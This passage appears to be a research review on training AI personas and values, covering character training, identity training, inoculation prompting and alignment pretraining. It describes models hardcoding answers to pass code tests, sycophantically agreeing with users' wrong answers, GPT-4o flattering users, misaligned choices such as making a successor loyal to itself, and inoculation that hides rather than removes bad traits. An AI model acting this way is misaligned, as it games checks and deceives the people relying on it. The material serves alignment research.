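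Trained personas withstood contrary instructions better than prompted ones. The researchers told models, for example, to ignore any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to check whether the persona was still recognisable. Prompted models often reverted to a generic assistant style. Activation steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and full character training did best on average. In another test, the original model gave the first answer and the trained model continued after "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score (1 means no errors) was 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the self-written data and 0.86 to 0.95 for models trained with it.

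This persistence is useful if the developer wants the whole character, but any side effects may persist too. The classifier identifies a persona from the text of an answer, so these tests don't show whether a model's values are as persistent as its tone.

Training a persona may make a model less accurate as a side effect. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, Qwen scored 54.7% before training, 47.9% with the "flourishing" persona and 47.4% with the loving one. The flourishing persona's drop is surprising because that persona is supposed to tell hard truths. But Gemma's scores rose slightly with the same two benign personas, and Maiya and colleagues describe only the misaligned persona's losses as notable. The study had no copy of Qwen trained on neutral answers, so it is unclear whether the character or the fine-tuning itself lowered the score. The researchers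 ran this test only on the three personas most concerned with values, so it doesn't show whether making a model poetic would affect its truthfulness.

### Training a name directly

A developer can set a model's stated identity by adding questions such as "Who made you?" to the fine-tuning data, with answers such as "I'm Ava, and Acme made me". These examples need to cover many wordings and languages, since models often give a wrong name in languages other than their developer's main one.

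Developers also remove unwanted identity claims from other training data. Lambert, for example, mentions deleting phrases like "as an AI model built by...". This prevents the data from directly contradicting the chosen name, but the teacher experiment suggests that when the answers come from another assistant, it isn't enough to make the model keep that name without firm identity training.

The side effects of training only a name are largely unknown. GPT-4.1 gave more harmful answers after it was fine-tuned to be Voldemort, but that name was already associated with cruelty. An invented name starts without such associations but can acquire them in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model to write in capitals when its prompt included "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it included "You are Bob". The model learned to connect each name with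 a style.

Training examples that teach a model its identity could accidentally link that identity to a writing style. If every example that names Ava is short and cheerful, the model may learn that Ava writes short, cheerful responses. A developer could reduce this risk by writing the examples in the model's existing style.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer wants a model to learn one thing from a set of answers but not another. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the answers the same but changes the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves out that request when people use the model. Tan and colleagues tested the idea at about the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose separate paper is also titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

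Suppose a training question asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and gives one test, with the numbers 3 and 7. The training answer is a function that always returns 7, which passes the test but is wrong for almost every other pair. This answer suggests that the assistant cheats if the prompt simply asks for a solution, but an honest assistant could give the same answer if the prompt says that the code should work only on the test provided.

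Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Before seeing the answer, the model gives a 10% probability to the Assistant being a cheat.

| Training prompt | Chance that an honest assistant gives this answer | Chance that a cheat gives it | Probability of a cheat after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 2% | 60% | 77% |
| Write code that works only on this test | 60% | 70% | 11% |

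The answer is identical in both rows, but it is strong evidence of cheating only in the first.

Wichers and colleagues tried this with a Qwen base model, training it only on answers that cheated in this way. When they trained it with an inoculation prompt, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than it did after ordinary training. With two of the four prompts, it performed better than before any training, probably because it had learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers. Unrelated prompts, such as an instruction not to use C#, worked much worse.

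The method can also separate two features of style. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and used almost none. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an inoculation prompt, the model later chose Spanish about 60% of the time, but it reliably chose French when the Spanish half had the inoculation prompt.

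Values can be separated from a narrow behaviour in the same way. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it without the prompt made the model misaligned, whereas training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers bad intent from the unpopular answers, and that the prompt accounts for it.

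### Why inoculation can remove too much

Wichers and colleagues also offer a rough formula for how strongly a model will show a trait under an ordinary prompt after inoculated training:

trait after training = trait before training + k × (trait in the training answers − trait the training prompt already brings out)

The factor k is the share of what the model learns under the training prompt that carries over to an ordinary prompt. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

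Suppose k is 1, the model starts with a playfulness score of 10 out of 100, and the training answers score 90. Ordinary training raises the model's score to 90. If the inoculation prompt already raises the score to 85, only 5 points are left to learn, and after training the model scores 15 without the prompt.

Inoculation can also weaken traits that the developer wants to keep. If a prompt that asks for playfulness also makes the model more empathetic, the model will learn less empathy from the training answers. Wichers and colleagues found this effect when they trained on playful, empathetic answers and inoculated against playfulness. When the answers were playful and brief, inoculating against brevity removed it and left most of the playfulness. The method therefore works best for traits that a prompt can bring out separately. This is hardest to do with closely linked traits, which are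 the ones a developer most needs to separate.

The effect can be very specific. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the assistant praised a user who was always right. Adding prompts that asked for praise during training made the model praise users less afterwards, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. To reduce the agreement, the prompt had to tell the model that the user's solution was correct. Even then, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

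### Hidden instead of removed

The developer has to know about an unwanted trait before writing an inoculation prompt for it, and realistic data can be harder to describe. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested a dataset of realistic cheating on tasks, and none of the first prompts cleanly reduced misaligned behaviour. The prompt that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the data. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that longer training weakens inoculation's effect. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked.

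A more basic problem is that a model may learn the unwanted trait but show it only under the training prompt. Riché and Warncke's post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* gives the example of training a model with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every prompt and testing it with a different one. If the model seems unchanged, it may have learned nothing, or it may have tied the bad behaviour to the original prompt. In terms of the formula, k may be small, in which case wanted traits will also seem to disappear. Riché and Warncke found across seven set-ups that researchers can misread their results if they don't control for this. In one set-up, restoring the wanted trait under the test prompt also brought back some of the unwanted one.

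A change of prompt can't fully explain the effect of inoculation, because the model still became misaligned when Tan and colleagues used a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention flawed code. But a prompt that describes a behaviour may be an especially good cue for it. Some of the inoculated models gave misaligned answers again when a system prompt mentioned writing code (the paper quotes it once as "You write secure code" and once as "You write insecure code"). In these models, inoculation had partly hidden the link between insecure code and harmful values.

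A name can also serve as an inoculation prompt. After teaching Qwen that Bob speaks Spanish, Tan and colleagues trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with the prompt "You are Bob". This reduced Qwen's later use of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction about Spanish did, although "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. A developer who wants to train on Claude's answers might put "You are Claude" in the training prompts so that the model doesn't take Claude's name as its own. The developer would need to test this by asking the model its name under many different prompts.

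*Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* replaces the prompt with a LoRA adapter that already carries the unwanted trait, and reports that this suppresses the trait more strongly. This could help with traits that are hard to request in words, though the developer still has to know which trait to suppress.

### Skills learned in another manner

Inoculation is useful only if a skill learned under one prompt is still available under another. One researcher tested this by training a model on two tasks at once, each in a different manner. For example, the model might learn to solve chess puzzles while sounding confident and to look up values in tables while hedging. The researcher then swapped the two manners and measured how much performance fell.

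On simple tasks, skills transferred almost completely between hedged and confident wording, and between bold and plain text. But a model that had learned to answer questions about events in 2024 with written reasoning got steadily worse, relative to its usual performance, at answering them without it. Chess also transferred poorly, even between bold and plain text. Late in training, the model's chess began to decline in the untrained manner while still improving in the trained one.

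Harder skills may therefore be more closely tied to the manner in which a model learns them, though chess differs from the other tasks in more than difficulty. In some cases, the models also stopped changing manner when asked, apparently because they had tied the manner to the task instead of the prompt. If that happened with inoculation against cheating, a model could keep cheating on code while behaving well in conversation.

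### Changing what a model reads about AIs

The methods so far leave the model's earlier associations in place. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to change those associations by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different text about AIs. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added artificial news articles, stories and papers in which AIs behaved well or badly. The added text made up about 1% of the data.

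They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it dilemmas with one aligned and one misaligned option. In a typical dilemma, the model decides whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself. The added documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

| Text about AIs in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
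|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the documents about well-behaved AIs persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on those documents. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well. Average scores across seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

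This intervention targets the link between being an AI and having certain values. Having the model respond to the same dilemmas in the role of a human character would show whether the intervention changed only that link or the model's values in general. Some results are also hard to explain. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Training on text about well-behaved AIs also failed to protect a model from emergent misalignment. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

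OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) suggests that the benefit may not extend to realistic situations. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents after pretraining, then gave it reasoning training but no safety training. The documents about well-behaved AIs still helped on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though less than before. But in ordinary chats and tasks with tools, the versions trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs scored about the same on average. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better.

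OpenAI used fewer documents than Tice and colleagues did in their main experiment and added them later, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the first results depended partly on how closely the questions resembled the documents.

Alignment pretraining can at least be combined with inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the effect of inoculation differed by no more than 3 percentage points between models with and without alignment pretraining.

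### Choosing a method and checking the result

| Method | What it can separate | What else moved | Where the link may reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character training | Tone from the decision to refuse | Opposite traits and self-description | Questions of fact |
| Identity training | The stated name from other training data | Largely unmeasured | Other languages and indirect questions |
| Inoculation prompting | Traits that occur in the same answers | Wanted traits that the prompt also brings out | Prompts that resemble the training prompt |
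| Pretraining text about AIs | Being an AI from behaving badly | Scores on some ability tests | Realistic chats and tasks with tools |

The best evidence that traits can be separated comes from inoculation prompting, where the training answers contain both traits but the model later shows mainly one. This method is also the most likely to hide a link between the traits, so a developer should test the model with the training prompt, paraphrases of it and unrelated prompts. If the unwanted trait returns under prompts that contain no instruction to show it, the model has learned when to show the trait.

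Even a change meant only to alter tone needs tests of other behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using people's thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter users and encourage bad ideas. Lambert notes that neither OpenAI's offline tests nor its trials with users caught this before release. The company withdrew the update within days. Counting only compliments could also have missed the problem, since Gemma could praise users less and still agree with their mistakes.

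After such a change, the developer should compare the model with a matched control trained in the old tone. Both need the same tests of:

- agreement with false claims, scored separately from praise
- refusal of harmful requests and of harmless ones that sound harmful
- stated name and maker, without a system prompt and in several languages
- accuracy on hard tasks, in both the old tone and the new one

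The developer should repeat these tests late in long conversations. They could then use how much changing the tone affects each of the other traits to estimate whether a smaller change would keep the side effects acceptable.
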